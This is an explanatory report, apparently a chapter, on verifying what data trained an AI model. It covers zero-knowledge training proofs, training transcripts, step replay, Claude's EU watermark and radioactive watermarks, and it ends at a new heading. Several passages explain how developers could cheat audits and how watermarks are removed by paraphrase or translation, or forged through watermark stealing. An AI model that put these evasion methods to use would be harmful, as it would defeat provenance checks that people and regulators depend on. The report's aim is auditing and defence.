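Each step's proof includes hashes of the model before and after that step, so the developer cannot skip a step or add an undeclared one. The software then merges the step proofs into one proof for the whole run.

Quotas work similarly. In one simulated case, the policy limited examples tagged "medical" to 5 percent of each pass through the data, and the developer proved compliance without showing any examples. When the researchers altered the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each step, the proof failed at once.

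On a server with several graphics processors, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for examples of up to 2,048 tokens. Merging 10,000 step proofs took another 8.7 minutes. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under 0.2 seconds. At rank 8, the rounding raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 2.2 percent and lowered scores for summarising and extracting information by only about 0.1 points.

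Proving 10,000 steps one after another at that speed would take almost 47 hours. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't name the language model or give its size. It also gives 10,000 steps for one pass, although its 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would make only 3,125.

The chain of hashes rules out extra data during fine-tuning, but it does not cover what the starting model had already learned. If someone had trained that model on pirated books, the proof would still verify.

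### The largest proofs and a frontier training run

Proofs that cover the training of a whole model have so far been produced only for small models. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reports that another system, zkDL, takes under a second per step for an eight-layer network of about the same size, with 64 examples in each batch.

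Even a modest language model is far larger. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1.61 billion parameters, trained in 80,957 steps, most of which used 4.7 million tokens. If zkDL's work grew in proportion to the parameters and the examples, counting each token as an example, proving one of those 4.7-million-token steps could take up to 137 days. Many machines could share the work, but frontier runs are thousands of times larger. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Frontier runs take more than 10²⁵, which is about 2,600 times as many and is the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

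Liang and colleagues say full proofs require too much computation to be practical for models of this kind. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also finds such methods usually too slow, but it cites a dissenting June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Liang's team tackles the easier problem of proving how well a finished model scores on test texts. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, then proves the score. The team estimates that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, based on the sum of measured times for the main operations.

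The auditor must choose the texts after the developer commits. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test in advance can craft the training data to suit it. One honestly trained model scored over 99 percent in the audit but under 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind. Even a fair test measures only what the model can do, so a good score doesn't show which data produced it.

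### Handing over a training transcript

If the auditor is allowed to see the data, the developer doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a training transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved during the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had already defined such a transcript and explained that an auditor cannot simply repeat the whole run because that would take as much computing power as the original.

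Choi and colleagues tested their method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and simulated several ways of cheating. The most reliable check is to retrain one of the 18 segments from its starting checkpoint and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because hardware introduces small differences, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

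A cheaper test relies on the model's memory. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d,

where loss measures prediction error. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text. If a developer has invented a checkpoint, the jump will be missing.

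The auditor can use the same scores to detect omitted data. The 10th percentile of jump sizes among held-out texts serves as a threshold. If the developer used everything it declared, very few declared texts should fall below this threshold. If 5 percent do, the developer may have left out up to half of the declared data (0.05 divided by 0.10), since omitted texts behave like held-out ones. With a sample of 1 percent of the data, this test could distinguish an honest GPT-2 run from one that had left out 5 percent of the data.

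A dishonest developer might also look for a second, harmless dataset that appears to produce the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the run's random seed from the hashes of all the data. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one bit of one document would produce a completely different order that doesn't match the saved checkpoints.

The memorisation test cannot detect added data because the auditor has no copy of the extra texts, but retraining can detect it. When the researchers secretly added program code amounting to 5 percent of one segment, the model's weights moved suspiciously far in that segment. The auditor therefore knew to retrain that segment, and the result differed from the reported checkpoint. Excluding retraining, the new tests took 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

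A small amount of extra data in a few segments would probably go undetected. If it affected only one of the 18 segments and caused no visible jump, an auditor who retrained two segments at random would have an 11 percent chance of choosing the affected one. Choi and colleagues accept that their method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor. A developer could also make small direct edits to the weights, or disguise a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on data that the model produces only during training.

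The declared program may itself be deceptive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a hypothetical program that pulls the model towards another one, which the developer could have trained secretly. Retraining a segment would reproduce the reported result, because the developer did run that program. One proposed safeguard is to make sure that the developer runs no large undeclared computations, which would require inspectors to monitor the developer's data centres as well as its records.

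### Replaying single steps

Two systems from September 2026 check single training steps instead of long segments, which leaves less room for hidden data. In Liu and Sharma's system, software running beside the training program records a fingerprint of the model's weights and a hash of the data at every step, and repeats a random 1 percent of the steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training the largest took at most 19 percent longer. The system almost always detected added, omitted or substituted text in the amounts earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

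Those tests spread the tampering evenly through the run. Replaying a random 1 percent of steps would catch at least one of 250 altered steps about 92 percent of the time, but it would catch a single altered step only 1 percent of the time. Checking more steps would improve the odds but take more computation. The recording software also runs on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer cannot forge its output. A zero-knowledge proof could replace that assumption, but it would be slower.

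Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different processors add in different orders, and the differences build up during training. For OPEN-1B, the team fixed the order of the additions and of the documents, so a training step gives the same bits on a cluster as on a single ordinary computer. If the developer had slipped an extra document into a step, an auditor who repeated that step with the declared data would almost certainly get a different result.

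The run took about 28 days on 48 graphics processors. The team published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and invited volunteers to repeat individual steps. If volunteers eventually repeat all 80,957 steps, starting from the published seed, they will have shown that nothing else went into the model. Few commercial developers would be willing to publish their entire training set to provide this evidence.

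### From raw data to an answer

A proof of training covers only one of the six stages that Balan and colleagues distinguish in a model's life cycle. They ask whether a proof at each stage can build on the one before, and in 2025 they found no system that linked all six stages.

| Stage | What existing tools can prove | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | That a cropped or resized picture comes from a signed original | Equally developed tools for other kinds of data |
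| Selection and processing | That a few operations, such as sorting and joining tables, were correct | Proofs for most of the filters and conversions in use |
| Training | That every update was correct, for small models | Proofs for large language models |
| Evaluation | That a secret model achieved a certain score on a public test | A way to hide the model's structure as well as its weights |
| Use | That an answer came from a committed model | In most systems, a link to the proof of training |
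| Unlearning | That the developer removed a record by an agreed method | Proof that users now get the corrected model |

The tools for pictures could help where ordinary signatures fail. One of them, VerITAS, proves that a picture with valid Content Credentials has undergone only permitted changes, such as cropping or resizing. A dataset builder could shrink a news photographer's signed original for training and attach such a proof, so recipients would not have to trust the builder's software. This requires the signed original, so it would not work with only a screenshot.

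Developers filter the raw text collection to produce the training set, and tools for proving this step are the scarcest. A quality filter is often a model, so the developer would have to prove its output for every document. Balan and colleagues cite a proof for one small language model, nanoGPT, that took 46 seconds. At that speed, proofs for a billion documents would take more than 1,400 years of computing, although proofs for a simple word-based filter would take much less.

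Users also need to know that the model answering them is the one whose training the developer proved. Proofs of training and proofs of use often round the model's numbers differently, so they may not describe the same model. ZKAudit avoids this by proving both training and use in one system, and it has been used to prove the training of an image model with 3.5 million parameters. Its estimated costs range from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a more demanding one.

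### Valid proofs for laundered text

Suppose all these links worked. A company uses a language model to turn a newspaper's subscriber-only articles into 3,000 questions and answers in new words, then uploads them as its own work under an open licence. A developer adds them in good faith to a set of 200,000 examples, commits to the set, and fine-tunes a model under a policy that allows only open licences. The proof correctly shows that the model was fine-tuned only on the committed set and that every example had a permitted licence label, but the model has still learned from the newspaper's articles.

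The developer could prove that the articles are not in the set, because none of their hashes appear in it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls training set membership an inherently fuzzy concept. A person might well count a close paraphrase as a copy, but the commitment covers only the exact bytes.

Designers of these proofs generally don't try to solve this problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authenticated and that the developer cannot craft or replace it, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training assumes the same. *ZKPROV* (2025) requires a signature on the dataset's metadata, but the company that paraphrased the articles could sign a false description of them.

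About 80 percent of OPEN-1B's training text comes from two collections of web pages, and Donaghy and colleagues relied on the filtering done by the collections' makers. Volunteers could repeat every step of the training run without finding out whether any of those pages had been copied from somewhere else.

A commitment would help if the newspaper recognised its own reporting in the 3,000 examples, because the developer could not then swap those examples for others and claim that the model had never seen them.

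## Watermarking Claude's text under the EU code

The company that turned the newspaper's articles into questions and answers used a language model to do it. If the model had left a watermark in its choice of words, the developer could have discovered that a machine wrote the examples the uploader had presented as original work. The watermark would not have identified the newspaper as their source. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to build such marks into their systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the first large developers to explain how it would comply.

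### Anthropic's announcement and what followed

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content and would watermark Claude's text and attach signed Content Credentials to files such as PNG and JPEG images. Both measures apply worldwide because, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company has no durable way to limit the text watermark to one region. The watermark contains no information about the user. Models launched in the EU from 2 August would support marking at launch, older models would follow over the coming months, and a detection service would come "soon".

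Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reported on 12 August that marking had begun, but Anthropic's explanation two days later still referred to future models. By early December the company's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed 19 models with watermarked text, some as old as Claude Opus 3. Text from six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a programmer changes the temperature or a related setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words. The list gives no start dates, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a page Claude wrote in September should have a mark.

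Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials with a free tool, but the text detector is in private preview. Regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other groups can apply to use it, as can selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* on 20 November that most people still could not test for the mark. Companies that want to clean a commercial training corpus are not among the eligible groups. Anthropic holds the key, so it could search its own corpora for Claude's text today, but its competitors cannot do the same with theirs.

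### What the EU code requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The code, which independent experts completed in June 2026, sets out technical measures for meeting this requirement. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with Article 50, and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

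The code requires at least two marks on images, audio and video: signed, timestamped metadata and an invisible watermark. For free-form text it accepts a watermark alone, on the grounds that such text cannot carry metadata. C2PA manifests can in fact be embedded in text as invisible characters, but they are fragile. Texts under 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, need no watermark.

Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, the code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts. Whoever runs the detector must delete each submitted text immediately after checking it. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the options, including a common interface that forwards each query to the right detector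 and a shared detector run by a group of signatories. Without such a system, a dataset builder would have to submit every document to every AI company, since each has its own key.

Publishers have a separate duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. The label belongs near the headline or in the colophon. A crawler could save it from there, but text extraction might then discard it.

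The code can do little about text already in circulation. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and nobody has to mark text generated before 2 August. Google's Gemini has watermarked text since 2024, as Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes, but most of what models wrote for the web between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the summer of 2026 has no watermark. Archives such as Common Crawl hold copies of those pages, and later marking rules do not change those copies.

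A signatory must also keep existing marks when its system transforms someone else's content, as far as is technically feasible. The passage IPTC quotes from the code covers only marks in metadata, so a model that paraphrases another company's watermarked article need not preserve the watermark, and would have no key to recognise it.

### Who has signed, and the problem of open weights

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section of the code, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere (European Commission, 2026). *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced text watermarking for the EU in October. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the signatories. The AI Act still applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output, but their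 absence makes it harder to know what marks to look for.

Several of these companies, both signatories and non-signatories, publish the weights of some models for anyone to download and run. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) distinguishes watermarks that software adds to text outside the model's computations from those built into the model's architecture or the generation process. The distinction matters for open-weight models because the person who runs the model also runs the program that picks each word, and can disable a watermark in that program by deleting a few lines of code.

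A mark trained into the weights would be harder to remove. The code's first draft suggested such marks for open-weight models, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger open-weight requirements in April, but according to Freshfields, the final version softened the rules on model-level marking. The drafters may have had little choice. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues evaluated the existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that none was durable against fine-tuning, merging with another model and compression. People routinely do all three to open models without trying to hide anything.

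Other jurisdictions require less for plain text. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, and California scheduled the marking duties in its AI Transparency Act to begin on the same day as the EU's.

| | Text | Images, audio and video | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Watermark if longer than 200 tokens | Signed metadata and a watermark | Provider must offer a detector |
| China | Visible notice, plus metadata if the text is in a file | Visible label and metadata, with watermarks encouraged | Platforms must look for the metadata and label posts |
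| California | Not covered | Hidden disclosure, plus a visible label if the user wants one | Provider must offer a free detector |

A visible notice informs the person who asked, but it disappears when that person copies only the answer. If a company did only what China's rules require, its chatbot's text would usually reach a crawler unmarked. Of the three, only the EU's rules push companies towards a mark that a dataset builder could find in copied text.

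### A published text watermark, step by step

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, but Anthropic has not released the details of its version. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed an older method with simpler arithmetic in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Miessler lists it among the public schemes based on word choice in *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text*.

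A language model gives every possible next token (treated here as a word) a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one word at random. To add a watermark, the software first combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to shuffle the vocabulary. It then favours a share γ of the words, say half, by adding a small bonus to their scores before picking. It shuffles again for the next word, so a word favoured after "and" may not be favoured after "the".

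A bonus of 2 multiplies a word's odds by about 7.4. Anthropic uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "grey" and "overcast" fit equally well. If each has a probability of 50 percent and only "grey" is on the list, the bonus raises its probability to 88 percent. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", a good model might give "Mathematica" 99.9 percent. "Mathematica" would still have 99.3 percent if every other word got the bonus and it did not. The mark therefore hardly affects facts. It builds up where the model has a free choice of words, and is sparse in factual prose and most program code.

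To test a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the list for each position and counts how many of the T words were favoured. In unmarked text, about γT should be favoured by chance. If the actual number is g, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

which measures how far the count lies above the chance level, in standard deviations. For 200 words and γ = 0.5, chance would give 100 favoured words. If the detector finds 130, z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 attempts.

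SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament rather than by adding a bonus to some words' scores. In a small version, the software draws four candidate words using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the one with a 1 and breaking ties at random. The two winners go through a second round with new numbers. The chosen word tends to have more 1s than chance would give it, and the detector looks for this surplus. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps the probability it had without the watermark.

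The complaint that watermarking must make writing worse because it interferes with word choice has some merit for the first method, whose bonus changes the odds of choosing certain words. It has less for SynthID-Text. When Google served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic, it found no significant difference in users' ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, says quality suffers only in very short texts. This was one reason for the 200-token threshold.

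### What editing and length do to the score

Suppose someone replaces half of the 200 words at random. If the list of favoured words were the same at every position, about 65 of the 130 favoured words would remain, and about 50 of the 100 new words would be favoured by chance. The expected count would be 115, and z would fall to about 2.1.

The watermark is harder to detect when the list depends on the preceding word. A position then counts as evidence only if both the word and the one before it survive, which happens at a quarter of the positions. The expected count drops to 107.5 and z to about 1.1. Using several preceding words weakens detection further, and Claude's watermark uses "a few".

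A fixed list of favoured words would resist editing better than a reshuffled one, but an outsider could discover it by counting which words the model overuses. Human texts on some subjects would also contain many of the favoured words. Reshuffling the list avoids both problems.

Longer text offsets some of the damage, because z doubles when the length quadruples. The following scores assume that 65 percent of the words were favoured before editing.

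| Words | Unedited | Half replaced, fixed list | Half replaced, list depends on preceding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 3,200 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

A 50-word forum comment can't be identified with any confidence even if it is unedited, while a long report might still be recognisable after heavy editing. Real edits are also less evenly spread than in this calculation. If someone rewrites only the second half of a 200-word text, a detector that examines the first 100 words separately would score z = 3 on average.

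### Testing a billion texts

A dataset builder might test a billion documents for the watermark. If people wrote all of them, a threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag about 32,000. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 to catch texts in which half the words have changed would wrongly flag about 18 million.

If 10 million marked texts of 200 words each are added and nobody has edited them, the higher threshold catches about 59 percent of them. It misses the rest because 130 favoured words is only an average, and many marked texts fall just below the threshold. Over 99 percent of the documents it flags are marked. But if half the words in each marked text have been replaced, the higher threshold catches only about 3 percent of these texts, even with a fixed list of favoured words. The lower threshold catches about half of them, or 5 million, but it also flags the 18 million human texts, so nearly four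 out of five flagged documents are human writing.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the flag is for. An accusation of cheating based on z = 2.1 would be indefensible, but a developer with more web text than it needs may not mind discarding 18 million human texts, which is 1.8 percent of the total. The loss grows with the number of watermarks. If ten companies used independent keys, each document would need ten tests, and at the lower threshold about 165 million of the billion human texts would be wrongly flagged at least once. At z = 4, only about 320,000 would be. A developer who checks for many companies' marks therefore has to use the stricter threshold and accept that it will miss most edited text.

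These figures assume an ideal case in which every document has 200 words, each word in a human text has an independent 50 percent chance of being favoured, and no human author has quoted a marked text. Web pages often repeat phrases, so their words are not independent. If a page contains "add to basket" 60 times and "basket" is favoured after "to", a naive detector counts one coincidence as 60. Good detectors count each repeated combination once, but menus, legal notices and lists could still raise the error rate.

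A developer can measure the detector's real false-positive rate instead of assuming it. Pages that Common Crawl saved in 2019 predate Claude, so they cannot contain its watermark. If the developer runs the detector on 100 million of them, every flag is a mistake, and the developer can raise the threshold until the number of mistakes is tolerable. This requires the detector's owner to allow 100 million queries.

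### Paraphrase, translation and forged marks

Two days after the first press reports about Claude's watermark, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described a surge of programs advertised as removing it. One had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. Most of these tools strip metadata or hidden characters, but Claude's watermark contains no hidden characters, so removing them does not affect it. One tool's developer admitted that its text-rewriting feature did not work yet. Nobody could verify any of the claims because Anthropic had not released a detector.

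Rewriting can hide a watermark, but this is harder in longer texts. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had people and language models paraphrase watermarked text. After strong paraphrasing by people, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to leave some phrases intact, and longer texts contain more of these phrases. Many documents in a corpus are shorter than 800 tokens, so the detector may miss the watermark in them after paraphrasing.

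Translation is more destructive because it replaces every word. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024), He, Zhou and colleagues had models answer in one language, then translated the answers into another. Detection fell to about chance, while the quality of the answers held up. Translating Claude's text with another company's unmarked system therefore removes the mark, but any text that Claude translates will carry Claude's mark, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

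Watermarks can also be forged. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes an attack that sends many queries to a watermarked model and compares its answers with ordinary text. Words that appear unusually often after a given word are probably on the favoured list. With enough of these estimates, an attacker can write new text that passes the detector, or remove the mark from the model's real output. The paper reports success rates above 80 percent for under $50 in queries.

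These experiments are two to three years old and none tested Claude's mark, so the exact rates may not apply to it. Models can now paraphrase better and at lower cost, which helps anyone trying to remove a mark. More recent designs may be harder to forge, but only tests by outsiders with access to the detector could show that Claude's mark is.

For a training corpus, forging a watermark matters less than removing one, because someone who forges a mark on their own text only gets that text excluded. But if a developer drops whole websites when many of their pages are marked, an attacker could get a rival's site dropped by filling its comment section with marked text. Genuine Claude output would work, so the attacker wouldn't need to forge anything. Developers can avoid this problem by testing comments separately from articles, which Graf and colleagues had already recommended as a defence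 against poisoning.

### Human writing that carries a mark

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could end up with documents marked as AI. These three uses affect the text very differently.

If Claude corrects 40 words in a 1,000-word essay, about 26 of the new words would be favoured under the idealised scheme, compared with 20 by chance. The essay would then contain about 506 favoured words instead of 500, giving a z of about 0.4, which is too low to detect. If Claude translates the same essay and 65 percent of the translation's words are favoured, z is about 9.5. Reformatting doesn't change the words, so it adds nothing to the text watermark, but if Claude produces a new file of a supported type, that file receives a Content Credential regardless of who wrote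 its contents. Anthropic describes a detected mark as a signal that Claude may have processed the content, not as proof that Claude was its original author.

An exclusion filter would therefore most affect people who write in one language and publish in another. If a Finnish engineer described a bridge repair in Finnish and had Claude translate the report, the filter would remove the English version from the corpus. It would keep a similar report that an American engineer wrote in English and had Claude correct for commas. The translation's facts and judgements come from a person, but its phrasing comes from a model. A developer who wants examples of human prose therefore has a reason to remove it, while one who wants reliable information about bridges does not.

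The watermark can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only who chose the words. The developer could keep marked documents in a separate group and decide by source, for example, admitting translated reports from engineering institutes. That would require an ordinary provenance record, in which a named publisher states what the model did.

### Filtering when many models leave no mark

Critics of marking point out that anyone who wants to avoid a watermark can use a model that doesn't have one. Open-weight models are free to download, and their users can switch off any watermark in the generating program. A website that publishes thousands of machine-written articles a day for advertising revenue has a strong reason to choose such a model if search engines or dataset builders begin to penalise watermarked text.

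Supporters can reply that most people who put machine-written text online aren't trying to evade filters. They paste an answer from whatever chatbot they already use into a review or a company blog. If the most popular chatbots watermark their text, a filter could catch much of this material, even though determined evaders would get through.

Both are right about different parts of the web, and how far each is right depends on shares that nobody has measured. Suppose that marked models write 60 of every 100 machine-written texts, that the mark survives copying and editing in 70 percent of those, and that the detector catches 90 percent of the surviving marks. The filter then removes about 38 texts and admits 62. Removing more than a third is worth some effort for a developer worried about volume, but the developer still can't describe the remaining corpus as human-written.

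The 62 would also be a skewed sample. They would include most short texts, most heavily edited ones and nearly everything from operators who deliberately chose an unmarked model. The advertising sites just described would be over-represented. Quality filters may catch some of their output, but a developer who looked only at the number of texts removed would overestimate how much the corpus had improved.

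Even if only some machine text is marked, a developer could use the marked texts to test classifiers that judge a text by its style and need no key, because those texts are almost certainly machine-written. If a classifier recognises only half of them, it probably misses at least half of the unmarked machine text too. Such classifiers make mistakes, and other models may write in a different style, but the developer can use the test to estimate how much machine text is getting through.

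All of this requires access to the detectors. At present each AI company can search for its own mark, and the largest companies benefit most because their chatbots write the most text. A smaller developer would have to wait for the shared arrangements due in February 2027. Even then, the code allows providers to restrict text detectors to verified experts, and they have the same security reason to do so as the owners of image detectors. The developer would also have to send its corpus to a competitor's server and trust the competitor to delete it, as the rules require, unless the provider supplied a detector that runs on the developer's own computers. The code permits that kind of detector, but anyone who had a copy could use it to practise removing the watermark.

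## AI output reused as training data

Developers who try to keep other people's machine-written text out of a corpus may still add their own. They have a language model rephrase web pages as clean prose or as questions and answers, which removes broken sentences and produces more text from a scarce source. The developers of the Comma models repeated some openly licensed sources up to 16 times. They could instead have had a model write 16 versions of each document, but every version would have had two origins, the document and the model that rewrote it.

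### Recording that one text came from another

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) documents a small rewritten dataset in enough detail to show what a lineage record could contain. The researchers started with 1,000 sentences composed with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each one 15 or 16 times. A third model scored every paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded those scoring 0.95 or less. A fourth model rechecked accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2 percent. The paper gives the paraphrasing instruction, the temperature setting and the judges' prompts. A developer could therefore sign a record for each paraphrase containing hashes of the original sentence and the paraphrase, the names of the models, the settings and the score.

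One of the original sentences is "The software update greatly improved system performance." Suppose the paraphrase is "Performance rose sharply after the update." A supplier can record that the second came from the first, and the signature shows who made that claim. Nobody can confirm the claim from the hashes, because neither hash contains information about the other sentence. A record that paired the paraphrase with an unrelated sentence would also pass verification. A dishonest supplier could paraphrase a newspaper's article and name an openly licensed report of the same event as the source.

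A recipient who has both texts can compare their meaning, as the judge models did. That would expose a random pairing but probably not the false newspaper record, because two reports of the same press conference also agree in meaning. Repeating the rewrite is a better test. To reproduce the paraphrase, the auditor needs the same model, instruction and settings, and the random numbers the software used to pick each word. This is feasible for a model with public weights if the software always adds numbers in the same order, as the OPEN-1B team's did. The weights of GPT-4.1 nano are not public, so the best evidence for its paraphrases would be a statement, signed by OpenAI, that the given input produced the given output.

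The developer also has to keep the originals. If it deletes them after the rewrite, the record still contains their hashes, but nobody can compare the texts or repeat the step. If the model adds a date it learned elsewhere, the record will attribute that date to a source that doesn't contain it.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

Distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. The stronger model often belongs to a different company, which may forbid this. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid using their models' output to train competing models.

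On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies alleged that the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate but objected to coordinated extraction, misused accounts and proxy servers. CyberInsider reports that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, and CyberScoop quotes them describing distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

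When the White House made similar accusations of deliberate campaigns in an April memo, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. This is evidence about accounts and network traffic, and earlier accusations rested on similar observations. According to Just Security, for example, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024.

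A provider's logs can show that thousands of accounts sent similar questions and which answers they received. To identify the company behind the accounts, investigators have to trace the traffic back through the proxies. The logs end when an answer leaves the provider's server, so they can't show whether anyone trained a model on it. Because the provider writes the logs, a trusted timestamp on each day's log would rule out later additions, but not entries that were false from the start. To show that a particular model was trained on the answers, investigators need evidence from the model itself.

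### How a watermark leaves a trace in another model

A text watermark can provide evidence that a model was trained on another model's output. Suppose a watermark makes a model produce "grey" more often than "overcast" after "cold and". A new model trained on that output will become slightly more likely to produce "grey" in the same position. The new model retains thousands of these small biases, and whoever holds the watermark's key can look for them. Researchers call a watermark that can be detected in this way "radioactive".

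In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, with and without a favoured-list watermark. They fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures containing different proportions of watermarked text. They then tested whether the owner of the watermark key, given different kinds of access, could detect a trace of the watermark in the fine-tuned models.

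| Marked share of the training text | Access to the new model | Tester has the marked text used in training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Weights | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1% | Answers only | Yes | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5% | Weights | No | below 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | Weights | No | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | Answers only | No | below 10⁻⁵ |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the new model had never trained on the marked text. A tester who has the new model's weights can feed marked text through it and record which word it would put next at each position. This recreates the exact contexts in which the watermark influenced the choice of words. A tester who can only query the model has to wait for the same word combinations to appear in its answers, which took about 10,000 queries in the experiment.

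The tests on the weights can detect a bias too small for any reader to notice. The watermark favoured a quarter of the vocabulary at each position, and the tests scored 225,000 predictions. Chance alone would give 56,250 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires a count about 4.3 standard deviations higher, or roughly 57,130, which is 25.4 percent of the predictions instead of 25 percent.

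The test produces false positives if it counts phrases that a model repeats from the tester's questions. Those questions are watermarked, so repeating their phrases also repeats the watermark. When the researchers left such repetitions in, the answers-only test returned an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text. When they excluded phrases from the question and counted each word combination only once, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

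All these students were fine-tuned briefly, with three passes over the data, and a model shows a clearer trace the more closely it fits the marked text. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the same effect to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, and lists the share of marked text, the size of the model and the fine-tuning method among the factors that matter. A model trained only once on scattered watermarked pages, among trillions of other tokens, would show a much weaker trace.

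### Attempts to remove or strengthen the trace

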